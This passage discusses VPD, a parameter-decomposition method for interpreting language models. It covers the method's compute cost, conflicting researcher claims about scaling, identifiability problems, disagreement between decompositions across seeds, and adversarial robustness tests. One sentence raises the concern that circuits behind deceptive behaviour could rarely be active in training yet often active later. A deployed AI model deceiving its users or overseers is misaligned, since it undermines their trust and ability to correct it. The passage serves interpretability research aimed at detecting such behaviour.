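The most obvious objection to VPD is the amount of computation it requires. Training ran for 400,000 steps, each on 64 texts of 512 tokens, or about 13 billion tokens. The network that predicts the importance values has roughly 540 million weights by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. By a rough count, training that network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. After training, finding the important parts for a new text takes about as much computation as nine forward passes of the original model, and requires no backward pass.

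The researchers' statements about larger models differ. In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey describe scaling it to large models as costly and risky because it requires vast computation. They instead look only for the parts that process chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask, and let one complicated part handle everything else. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports results on a model with 27 billion parameters, but it uses a different method, which turns each weight matrix into units with few connections, so it doesn't show that VPD would work at that size.

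A reader in the forum discussion raised a different concern, that the method relies on each part mattering on only a small share of tokens, while the mechanisms most worth finding might be in use much of the time. For example, circuits behind deceptive behaviour could be rarely active on the original training data but often active after later training. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find common mechanisms, such as the two parts behind attention to recent tokens, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

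The reply concedes that many circuits in one layer, all in use at every position, would be hard to separate. In theory, separating them still gives a lower training loss, unless they are always in use together. If they are, all their parts have an importance of 1 and no mask ever changes them. Any other split of the same total into equally many rank-one parts then gets the same loss, so the method cannot identify the right split.

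It is also uncertain whether the rest of the model has a single right split. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds and matched each part with its most similar counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, well above the 0.01 for untrained parts but far from agreement. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, a part's role describes the network only when taken together with the other parts of the same decomposition.

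Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a perfect robustness score would be undesirable. A network can contain more circuits than units, and the idle circuits then add small errors that normally cancel, like the 100 small parts above. An unrestricted adversary could remove only the idle circuits whose errors push the output one way, and the method would have to label every idle circuit as important. In evaluation, they therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ values for all the texts in a batch, so that it can't exploit accidents in a single text.

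The divergence of 25 after 160 steps occurred under this restriction, with 128 texts in the batch, so quirks of single texts can hardly explain it. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that the decomposition should be judged by whether it withstands the removals people would actually make, such as deleting the parts a model uses for biology. Those removals are unlikely to match the adversary's choices. They expect that better training could make the parts considerably more robust, but they don't know how robust the parts must be before explanations of single inputs can safely be combined.
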